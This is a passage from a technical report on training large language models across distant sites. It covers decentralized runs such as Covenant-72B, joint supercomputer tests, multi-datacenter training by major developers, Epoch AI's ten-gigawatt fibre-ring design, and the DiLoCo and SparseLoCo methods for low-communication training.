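The MMLU result shows how much the data can matter. Covenant AI finished the run with a short phase on higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, that made up just over 1% of all tokens. The model scored 62.5 on MMLU before this phase, behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, and scored higher than both afterwards. No control run trained the same model on the same data in one place, so the benchmarks do not show how much the rare and compressed exchanges lowered the model's quality.

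LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned in 2026. This is not a criticism of the training method, since a run with one-eightieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 could hardly have produced a current frontier model even in a single data center.

### The runs before and after

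INTELLECT-1, the best-known earlier run, used up to 14 of its sponsors' eight-GPU servers at once. Prime Intellect approved the contributors, so it didn't need a system like Gauntlet to deal with strangers, although The Decoder reported that it wanted to open later runs to the public. The servers exchanged updates after every 100 batches, computing for about 38 minutes and then communicating for 8.3 minutes. Covenant AI cut the communication time to 70 seconds for a model seven times as large, using better compression and perhaps faster connections.

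Nous Research's Consilience 40B had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and used nearly five times as much compute, yet it did worse on all seven benchmarks. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than random guessing among four answers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Lidin and colleagues tested the saved model from the first run of a project that was still in progress and had to use different software for it. Even so, the result shows why parameter and token counts are a poor summary of what a decentralized run has achieved, since they measure how much computation the machines did rather than how much the model learned.

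Orion-100B, a 2026 test by Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, had 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B. Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind. But Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. It used about one-seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute, so it is best understood as a speed test. Macrocosmos divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and rented 48 separate A100s from several providers in five US data centres. The system trained about 65% as fast as Cruz estimates the same GPUs would in one place.

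Cruz argues that this approach makes participation cheaper, because one A100 costs $1.25 an hour and a complete replica costs $20, compared with $50 for a Covenant peer. But the training itself was not cheaper. Orion performed around 70 trillion useful FLOP/s per dollar of hourly cost, compared with 80 trillion for a Covenant peer whose updates the validator used. Macrocosmos was also the only participant in this test and paid for every machine, though it plans to admit outside contributors later.

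In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the standard peer was a single server. Twenty servers would fit in one room. Twenty Covenant peers of the minimum size have 160 GPUs in total, and Meta used about a hundred times as many for Llama 3.1. The two runs are therefore strong evidence that separate owners can train a model together over long distances, but weak evidence about joining large clusters, where every site first has to coordinate hundreds of GPUs internally and the owners are institutions with their own rules.

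### Tests that joined supercomputers

No public run appears to have pretrained a large model on clusters of hundreds of GPUs under separate owners. Two tests on government supercomputers in 2026 each met some of these conditions. One used many GPUs, but only to adjust an existing model, and the other trained a model from scratch but used only one node at each site.

The first, *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on chemistry questions. It used 1,788 GPUs in four US Department of Energy supercomputers: Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at a centre in California. The machines trained separately for about 40 minutes, sent their models to a server at Argonne for averaging, and repeated this eight times. The model's error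 on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37.

The averaged model did better than any of the four local ones. But each site had its own type of chemistry question, so the local models had not been trained on most of what the test covered. The result shows the benefit of combining the sites' data, which was the experiment's purpose, since laboratories often have data they cannot move. It is not evidence that pooling computing power worked better than using one machine.

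With 64 nodes, Aurora processed about 2,100 examples per second and Frontier about 1,000. Polaris and the part of Perlmutter in the joint run processed around 250 each, largely because their GPUs had less memory. Together, the other three supercomputers added about 70% to Aurora's speed. Aurora has more than 10,000 nodes, and its speed grew almost in proportion to the number in use, so another 64 would probably have added more than the other three supercomputers did.

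All four machines also belong to one government department, so the team could reserve them for the same hours. A coalition of independent institutions would have to agree on shared hours for every session or cope with separate queues.

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, had to cope with job queues. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. A central coordinator assigned each site one portion of the text at a time and returned it to the pool if the site dropped out. Sites dropped out four times during a 24-hour run, but the coordinator had to take back only 1.2% of the portions, and no text was lost or counted twice.

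The system was reliable, but training was slower and the model was worse than on a single cluster. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a lower value is better. Snellius alone reached a perplexity of 28.2 in under six hours. Snellius and LUMI together took almost twenty hours to train on the same number of tokens and reached only 37.5. With Frontier added, perplexity was 34.7.

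Part of the delay came from unequal hardware. When both sites received batches of the same size, Snellius finished early and sat idle for 75% of each computing phase. Giving Snellius larger batches cut its idle time to 8%. Exchanging and saving the model also took around 110 seconds, regardless of how long the sites had trained. In a separate test at LUMI, exchanging and saving took up 32% of the time when the exchange happened every 100 steps and 3% when it happened every 2,000 steps.

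Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that the benefit is "operational rather than competitive". Research centres award computing time separately, and a group with small awards at three centres can now combine them in one run. A group that can get the same total at one centre is better off running there.

### Simulations, unclear cases and plans

The same team estimated how queues would affect a longer run, using a simplified model in which no site waits for another. Starting each site as soon as it was free shortened the run by 18% to 43% compared with waiting until all were available. Pooling brings little when one site can finish before another starts, as in one scenario where Snellius completed the whole job alone in 38 hours while LUMI had a 40-hour queue.

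The blockchain company 0G says that its training method, DiLoCoX, works for a model with 107 billion parameters, which would be larger than Covenant-72B. 0G itself describes Covenant-72B as a finished model that anyone can download and DiLoCoX as a framework. The phrase "bandwidth-limited environment" in its announcement could mean distant data centres or artificially slowed links within a single one. Neither would show that independent owners pooled large clusters, so DiLoCoX is better treated as a demonstration of a communication method.

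The most concrete European plan is BOOM, a 14-billion-parameter model to be trained on 11 trillion tokens by supercomputers in at least three countries (Ciccone, 2025). Seven European machines that Ciccone lists have about 71,000 GPUs and similar chips between them. The first stage used 400 GPUs on one of these machines, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, to process 2.5 trillion tokens in 21 days, and was also meant as a baseline for judging the joint run. At the time of the presentation, the team had tested low-communication training from a saved copy of this model and still listed expansion to other countries as a next step.

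The plan depended heavily on further grants. The first stage used about 200,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours granted, and at that rate, training on all 11 trillion tokens would take almost 900,000.

Two other projects received more computing time. EuroHPC JU, the European body that funds shared supercomputers, lists an award of 600,000 node-hours on Italy's Leonardo, starting in August 2025, for *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models*, which involves a 27-billion-parameter model. It also lists 800,000 node-hours on LUMI, starting that November, for *Joint Proof of Concept*, which involves a 32-billion-parameter model. The second project would send pieces of text to "dozens or hundreds" of computing nodes across Europe and merge the models they return. Its description is a proposal with no measurements, although it says the training "proves" the approach is possible. Each award was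 for a single machine, so neither is evidence that several supercomputers trained together.

Public institutions have completed larger training runs without pooling. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how Swiss institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the national supercomputer Alps. Training on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Covenant-72B. A country with a machine like Alps has little technical reason to look for partners unless it wants to train a model too large for that machine.

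### What keeps a coalition together

Covenant-72B's peers paid for their servers in ordinary money and received Bittensor tokens. This let Covenant AI attract hardware without negotiating a contract with each owner, but it made the project depend on the token's price and on the people with influence over the network. The arrangement broke down within weeks of the model's announcement.

In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it in practice and of putting pressure on Covenant AI by stopping token payments to its projects and selling tokens. The token lost 15% of its value within two hours. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves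 replied that he had no power to stop the payments. He said he had sold a small part of his holdings because the projects were not running, and that the sale affected payments just as anyone else's would. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network.

The public record does not settle who was right. Either way, peers who had rented servers expecting to earn tokens faced a sudden loss from a dispute they had no part in. Dare and Steeves had co-written the Gauntlet paper a year earlier. The scoring system they helped design could be used to score updates from strangers, but it had no bearing on a dispute between the organiser and the network that paid for the run.

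National supercomputers avoid this problem because public funds cover the cost, but they limit how researchers can use them. BOOM had a three-month grant on a machine without internet access. Many centres end every job after one to three days, and Frontier's network cuts off the long-lived connections that the training software would normally use. Palanciyan and colleagues found technical ways around several such rules. Ciccone saw no remedy for others except "negotiation with sysadmin and leadership". The 32-billion-parameter project would have participants sign an agreement on how they store, isolate and delete data. Its description does not cover what happens to the model if a partner withdraws.

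Withdrawal matters because every partner in these runs has a full copy of the model and could leave with the latest version after any exchange. This was harmless for Covenant-72B because Covenant AI released the model for anyone to use. Governments that wanted to keep a joint model secret would have to trust every partner with it from the first exchange. They could split the model into pipeline stages so that no partner held all of it, but the sites would then have to communicate constantly, and no partner could continue the run alone.

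Unequal hardware makes the bargain even harder. In both supercomputer tests, one site was much faster than some of its partners and gained relatively little from their help. Giving faster sites more work reduces waiting. In Palanciyan and colleagues' system, it also gives those sites more weight in the averaged model, because each update is weighted by the number of tokens used to compute it. The partner a coalition needs most is therefore likely to gain the least from joining, unless the others can offer money, data or political support.

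## Training across several campuses owned by one company

A company that trains a model across its own data centres can decide how much work each site does without bargaining with partners, and nobody can leave halfway through with a copy of the model. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that the largest clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs, that clusters of more than 300,000 were in preparation, and that power supply, permits and other constraints were pushing synchronous training at a single site close to its limits. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle shows that those limits were further off than the report suggested. Even so, by the end of 2025 Google, OpenAI and Meta had all trained models in more than one data centre.

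### What developers have disclosed

Google trained the first Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. It grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096. Each superpod held a full copy of the model, and the superpods trained synchronously. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said the training took place at several sites, with several clusters at each. Google has not said how many sites there were or how far apart they were.

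For the later Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI estimates that Google used 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 newer TPUs each, which would have drawn 20 to 200 megawatts. Based on the likely size of the run, it guesses that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings. One site can supply 200 megawatts, so if that guess is right, Google probably split the run because of where its chips already were.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters at once, but has not said how many there were, how large they were or how far apart. In a paper on the power swings that big training jobs cause, it also mentions jobs that fill several data centres on the same grid. Data centres on the same grid can still be far apart, because one grid serves most of the eastern United States.

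Meta has published much more. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pretrained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta used data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between the zones of a building, and kept the kinds of parallelism that need the most communication inside a zone. Only 11.3% of the traffic went between buildings. The software sent each layer's gradient to the other buildings as soon as it was ready, while the GPUs were still working on earlier layers.

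The paper doesn't map the buildings, but its delay figures limit how far apart they could be. Between buildings, 99% of messages arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Light travels about 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings can't have been much further apart than that. Llama 4 is therefore strong evidence about very large runs on one campus or in one neighbourhood, but little evidence about runs across distant campuses.

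Meta expects to need regions more than 200 kilometres apart for models that train on millions of GPUs. Its engineers put spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre between clusters of H100s and ran models with 17 and 40 billion parameters, then simulated larger jobs. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, data parallelism between sites worked better than pipeline parallelism. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts, called experts, for each token, so its gradient is large compared with the amount of computation. With enough experts, pipeline parallelism between sites worked better. The engineers excluded DiLoCo and other methods that change the result of training, because these would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the models.

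### Tests over longer distances

In a published test, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, so training across the two sites was about 4% slower.

Nvidia kept the loss small by limiting what crossed the long link. The GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, so that each GPU held the site's total for one slice of the model. Each GPU then combined its slice with the matching slice from the other site, and the GPUs at each site shared the combined slices. The long link carried each site's total once, rather than separate gradients from every replica. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

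Both sites belonged to Oracle's cloud business, so the test involved one customer and one cloud provider. It used fewer than a fifth as many GPUs as the training of Llama 3.1. Nvidia reports the speed, but not the capacity of the link, the length of the test or the quality of the resulting model. Quality is a smaller worry here than with DiLoCo, because the sites still averaged their gradients before each update.

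Google has tried much slower links. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) developed a version of DiLoCo that tolerates failures at individual sites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, one full gradient would take 38 to 96 seconds to cross such a link, which made synchronising after every batch impractical. The test is evidence that Google could use spare chips in distant regions without special fibre, though the model was far smaller than Google's largest.

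Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network, which is meant for training across distant regions of Azure, its cloud service. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to draw several gigawatts, and a second Fairwater site near Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, joined the network in 2025. These announcements describe the network's capacity and purpose but don't document a training run. The 400 terabits per second also seems to be the total for the whole network, so the capacity between any two sites may be lower.

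### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

The largest published plan for a multi-campus run is a calculation that Epoch AI made in 2025. Nobody has built the network or trained the model. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre joining them. The calculation goes as follows:

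1. Ten gigawatts can power about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation they perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 1,300 times the compute of Llama 3.1.
2. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
3. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text in a batch barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI puts this at 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs 1.8 million updates, and each batch may take 4.8 seconds.
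4. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, a synchronisation must take less than about 250 milliseconds.
5. A signal needs 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. Switching equipment at the 23 sites adds less than one millisecond.
6. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second carries it in about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to nearly 220.

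Each site sends data only to its two neighbours. Partial sums travel around the ring in both directions until every site has the total, so no link has to carry 23 separate gradients.

Laying the fibre would cost about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself about $6,700, which comes to $290 million for the ring. Switches would add $120 million. The $410 million total is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI expects the data centres to cost, not counting the racks, which would cost another $150 billion.

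The estimate does not list transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back, separately. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, every link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the ring. At an illustrative price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, four times the cost of the rest of the network. Epoch AI's conclusion would still hold, because the network would cost only slightly more than 2% of what the buildings cost.

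### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how changing one assumption affects the timing. As in Epoch AI's calculation, the GPUs are idle while the sites synchronise.

| | Computing per batch | Synchronisation | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI's design** | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5% |
| **Fibre route twice as long** | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
| **Batch of 730 million tokens** | 3.2 s | 0.22 s | 7% |
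| **Batch of 63 million tokens** | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 80% |
| **Links of 400 terabits per second** | 4.8 s | 2.9 s | 61% |

Distance hardly matters. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, about twice that of a straight 1,000-kilometre fibre, so the second row is realistic.

The length of the run depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch, and with batches that small the sites would synchronise so often that the run would take 80% longer. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion comes from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. Applying that rule to DeepSeek's batch gives about 730 million tokens, which would slow the run only slightly. This assumes the rule holds for a data set more than a hundred times as large as DeepSeek's, and nobody has trained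 on that much text.

The last row uses the capacity that Microsoft claims for its network. That capacity is too low for the imagined model, but it could synchronise a model with almost 5 trillion parameters as quickly as Epoch AI's links would synchronise one with 72 trillion. If Microsoft can provide that capacity between individual sites, existing plans may therefore be enough to train models much larger than Llama 3.1.

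Much of the traffic in Epoch AI's design comes from using a mixture-of-experts model. The 4 trillion active parameters determine the amount of computation, but the sites must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would take as long to compute but need links only one-eighteenth as fast. Meta's findings suggest that a developer with a model like Epoch AI's might prefer pipeline parallelism between sites, in which case the required link speed would have to be calculated differently.

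These estimates assume that communication and computing don't overlap. Meta and Nvidia both overlap them, and doing the same here would hide some of the delay in every row.

The 5% covers communication but not breakdowns. If each site were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 23 would be available at once only 79% of the time. The software would have to carry on without a missing site and bring it up to date later, as software for volunteer networks and pooled clusters already does at a much smaller scale.

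The data centres would also need practically all of the 23 plants' spare capacity, which totals 10,031 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to supply that much, and uses them to show roughly how much power the region has. That total is a yearly average. Many of the plants stand idle until demand peaks, and during those hours the data centres would have to slow down or find electricity elsewhere.

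### One large site or several

Epoch AI considers the design feasible but expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure, and engineers have to schedule work, save copies of the model and recover from errors across many sites. The developer also needs permits and skilled workers in many places, and laying fibre across state lines requires further permits.

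Another risk is that training methods will change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true, so a company that had spread its chips over 23 sites could not fully use a new method that needed much more communication. The growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data currently favours training across distant sites, but a company building for the next decade can't count on that continuing.

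The case for several sites is that electricity grids struggle to supply one very large one. Connection requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than planned, because it would be harder to replace than several smaller customers in different regions. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. However, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

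Epoch AI therefore predicts that companies will "only resort to decentralized clusters when no other option is available". It expects them to use single sites for up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for more than ten gigawatts. A single site could still reach that upper range, since Crusoe says its planned campus in Wyoming could grow from 1.8 gigawatts to 10. The design is thus better read as a fallback that would ease a shortage of large sites than as a forecast of how companies will build.

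### Different hardware and slow links

The designs so far assume similar hardware and very fast links. Some developers have neither, because they acquired their clusters at different times and for other purposes. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, describes how one provider trained a 100-billion-parameter model over 33 days on up to nine clusters with just over 10,000 AI chips of several kinds. Coordinating the clusters took less than 6% of the training time.

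Each cluster trained separately for many steps and then sent its changes to a central server, which updated the shared model immediately instead of waiting for the slower clusters. A slow cluster's changes therefore start from an old version of the model, which can disrupt training. In a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters, a simple version of the method failed to train the model properly when the clusters differed in speed. Di-PS avoids this by comparing each update with earlier ones and penalising any that look abnormal.

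A newly built cluster failed 31 times during the run, while the other eight failed ten times in total. The central server kept a failure in one cluster from stopping the rest.

The clusters had a combined rated speed of about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 3,300 H100s. If all of them had worked throughout at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times as much as Covenant-72B. The true figure is probably lower because clusters joined and left during the run. Still, the run is much better evidence than Covenant-72B that whole clusters can train together over slow links. It doesn't show that separate owners could do the same, because one provider controlled the schedule and the server.

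The provider's reasons differed from those in Epoch AI's design. More than 98% of language-model jobs need fewer than 100 chips, so it may make sense for an organisation to own many modest clusters and only occasionally want to combine them. Small clusters are also cheaper to wire. By the paper's estimate, one network for 10,000 chips needs about 400 switches, while ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 240 in total.

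In November 2026 the start-up Core Automation reported a run over a far greater distance. It trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two differently equipped clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart, joined by a link of 25 gigabits per second. Its achievement was coping with a slow link and unequal hardware, more than covering the distance. A signal crosses 14,500 kilometres of fibre in about 70 milliseconds, but an uncompressed gradient for the model would take 20 seconds to pass through the link, and almost as long if the clusters were in neighbouring towns.

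Core Automation probably rented both clusters, perhaps from different providers. Axios (2026) reported in August that Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the company that year and that it was seeking up to $500 million. A company less than a year old is unlikely to have built data centres on two continents.

If so, the run falls between a multi-campus run and pooled clusters. One developer chose the hardware, paid for it and kept the model, so the run needed neither a scoring system like Gauntlet nor an agreement among partners. But it depended on landlords who could end a lease or raise the price, and the link between its clusters was more like the links in INTELLECT-1 than Microsoft's network. The run is evidence that a single tenant can combine dissimilar clusters, but it doesn't show whether two owners with different aims would keep a joint run going. The distance and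 the parameter count don't indicate how much computing power the run used, because a 32-billion-parameter model can train on a few dozen servers or on thousands.

### Why this does not widen access to chips

Spreading a run over several campuses helps a developer that has the chips, or the money to buy them, but no single site with enough electricity. It does not reduce the number of GPUs needed. Nvidia's test used 3,072 GPUs both when they were all in one city and when they were split between two. Epoch AI's design needs 3.7 million GPUs whether they are at one site or 23, and its network is cheap only relative to the racks, which cost $150 billion. Being able to place GPUs 1,000 kilometres apart therefore does not help someone who cannot buy or rent them.

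The sites are also far larger than most outsiders could build. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design would hold nearly seven times as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3.1, so its owner could train a very large model without a partner.

Core Automation's run comes closest to an exception. A developer that can't find one provider with enough chips might rent two smaller clusters of different kinds and combine them. This gives the developer more choice, which could matter when large clusters are scarce. But it still has to pay for every chip, and each provider can still refuse to rent to it.

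## Experiments on training with little communication

The large runs provide little evidence of how much quality a model loses when its replicas rarely exchange updates, because developers seldom train the same model again in one place for comparison. Researchers have made that comparison in controlled experiments, mostly with models far smaller than Covenant-72B. The results depend heavily on how many replicas share the work.

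### How DiLoCo works

In the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced, one round goes as follows:

1. Every replica starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each replica trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, often hundreds, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference shows how far it has moved and in which direction.
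4. The replicas average their differences. The average is *Δ*.
5. The software treats *Δ* as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the old parameters. All replicas start the next round from the result.

The last step is called the outer update. It uses momentum, which means that it keeps a running total *m* of earlier averages, so that movements in a consistent direction build up:

*m* ← *βm* + *Δ*

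*θ* ← *θ* − *α*(*Δ* + *βm*)

Here *β* sets how slowly old averages fade and *α* sets the size of the update. Momentum makes a large difference. In a later test, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it, while conventional training reached 2.69 (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*).

The 2023 experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and eight replicas that trained for 500 steps between exchanges. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing and text reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single replica that made eight times as many updates did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

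Longer gaps between exchanges made the model somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps between exchanges than at 50. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that the replicas drift further apart over longer gaps, so their average becomes a poorer guide to the update that conventional training would have made.

The 2023 paper also reports that perplexity fell from 15.08 with eight replicas to 14.95 with 64. Each added replica brought its own computing power and text, so the 64 replicas used eight times as much of both for an improvement of less than 1%. The result therefore doesn't show that splitting a run is harmless. To measure the effect of splitting, an experiment has to divide a fixed total of computing power and text among more replicas.

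### Exchanging while the machines compute

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the replicas send it all in one burst and wait for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the merged version a few steps later. The merged fragment is slightly out of date by then, but a short delay hardly affects the model's quality.

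Douillard and colleagues built on this in Decoupled DiLoCo, the version that Google tested across four US regions in 2026. They used 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged once every 24 steps. The replicas also no longer have to run at the same speed. A central program waits briefly for more fragments if there is time, then merges those that have arrived, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more text.

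A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight replicas did about as well as one trained conventionally. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. A smaller model's image score was 36.8 with two or four replicas and 37.6 with eight, but fell to 33.6 with 16, while its text score barely changed. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce the drop at 16 replicas.

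They also found that merging gets harder in part because updates from different replicas point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. The average of 16 updates is about a quarter as long as a single one. Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions separately to restore the lost length, which raised the image score with 16 replicas from 28.2 to 33.6.

The figures on reliability come from simulation. With 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight replicas would keep 88% of the computing time useful. Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) compares this with 27% for conventional training. The paper also gives 58% for conventional software that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The 58% figure is the fairer comparison because Google already has such software.

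In Google's real test across regions, eight replicas trained about as fast as eight in one data centre, while conventional synchronisation over the same links was at least ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

### How SparseLoCo compresses an update

Decoupled DiLoCo can also round each number in an update to four bits. In a test, this raised the loss by only 0.09%, while rounding to two bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, nevertheless uses two bits and discards most of the numbers. This works because each replica stores what it left out, a technique called error feedback.

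After its local steps, a replica has an update *Δ* and a stored remainder *e* from earlier rounds. It then does three things:

*e* ← *βe* + *Δ*

*s* = *Q*(Top-*k*(*e*))

*e* ← *e* − *s*

The first line multiplies the remainder by *β* (0.95 in the experiments) and adds the new update. In the second line, Top-*k* selects the *k* entries with the largest absolute values in each block of 4,096, and *Q* rounds them to two bits. The replica sends the result, *s*. The third line subtracts *s* and keeps the rest, including the rounding errors.

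Suppose a parameter changes by 1 unit in every round, but only entries above 5 are in the top *k*. Its remainder grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85, 3.71, 4.52 and then 5.30, so the replica sends it in the sixth round. Small but consistent changes therefore reach the other replicas after a delay.

Covenant-72B's peers kept 64 numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number kept needs two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since there are 4,096 possible positions, so a compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. An uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, which is 146 times as many. At 16 bits per number, a common format for gradients, it takes 73 times as many. The compression can be somewhat greater if the software packs the positions more tightly, as Sarfi and colleagues did.

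The main test used eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, which exchanged updates every 15 steps. Keeping 128 numbers per block gave a loss of 2.70, almost as good as the 2.69 of conventional training and better than DiLoCo's 2.76. Keeping only 32 gave a loss of 2.79. Covenant AI's choice of 64 is between the two, but its run had more replicas and twice as many steps between exchanges, so these results do not directly measure how much that choice reduced its model's quality.

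Surprisingly, a replica can send less than under DiLoCo and end up with a better model. Sarfi and colleagues think the stored remainder serves the same function as momentum. When they replaced DiLoCo's shared momentum with a separate one for each replica and removed the largest entries after every round, the loss stayed at 2.76.

A drawback of SparseLoCo is that each replica's download grows roughly in proportion to the number of replicas. Compressed updates contain values for different positions, and in Covenant-72B every peer downloaded all the selected updates separately. When replicas average full updates instead, they can add the numbers together as they pass them on, so each machine handles about the same amount of data however many take part.

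### One update over three kinds of link

Communication time depends on both the link speed and the training method. For example, an update to a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Each replica sends its own update and receives the merged one, so 288 gigabytes cross its link. The table gives the time this takes at Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed, the link speed in Core Automation's run, and the link speed in the ten-gigawatt design. With SparseLoCo, each replica instead sends one compressed update and receives one from every other replica.

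| | 60 megabits per second | 25 gigabits per second | 6 petabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 bits, no compression** | 10.7 hours | 92 seconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
| **4 bits** | 2.7 hours | 23 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| **SparseLoCo, 2 replicas** | 9 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 0.005 milliseconds |
| **SparseLoCo, 20 replicas** | 88 minutes | 13 seconds | 0.05 milliseconds |
| **SparseLoCo, 1,000 replicas** | 3 days | 10.5 minutes | 2.6 milliseconds |

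These times leave out the signal's travel time, which adds about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres of fibre. On the fastest link, this delay is far longer than the time needed to send the data, so compression would save a multi-campus run almost no time. Such a run can exchange full gradients after every batch and avoid any loss of quality from DiLoCo.

At 25 gigabits per second, infrequent exchanges matter more than compression. Covenant-72B's peers computed for 20 minutes between exchanges. On that schedule, a replica that spent 92 seconds on each uncompressed exchange would still compute 93% of the time. With 20 replicas, SparseLoCo's compression would raise this to 99%.

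On the home connection, the same replica would spend only 3% of its time computing without compression and 19% with SparseLoCo. A slower computer would spend a smaller fraction of its time waiting because its computation would take longer, but a gaming PC cannot hold a 72-billion-parameter replica. The first column therefore describes a data-centre server on a home connection, which is an unlikely combination.

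With SparseLoCo (bottom row), each replica downloads the compressed updates of all the others. At about 146 replicas, this takes as long as an ordinary uncompressed exchange, and with more replicas it takes longer. A central server could add up the updates first, but with 10,000 replicas it would have to receive about 20 terabytes each round.

### What eight replicas cost

The best evidence on how splitting a fixed amount of work affects model quality comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both conventionally and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. Every model processed 20 tokens per parameter, however many replicas shared the work, and the replicas merged every 30 steps. They searched for good settings for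 each combination, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences. They then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained on up to four replicas.

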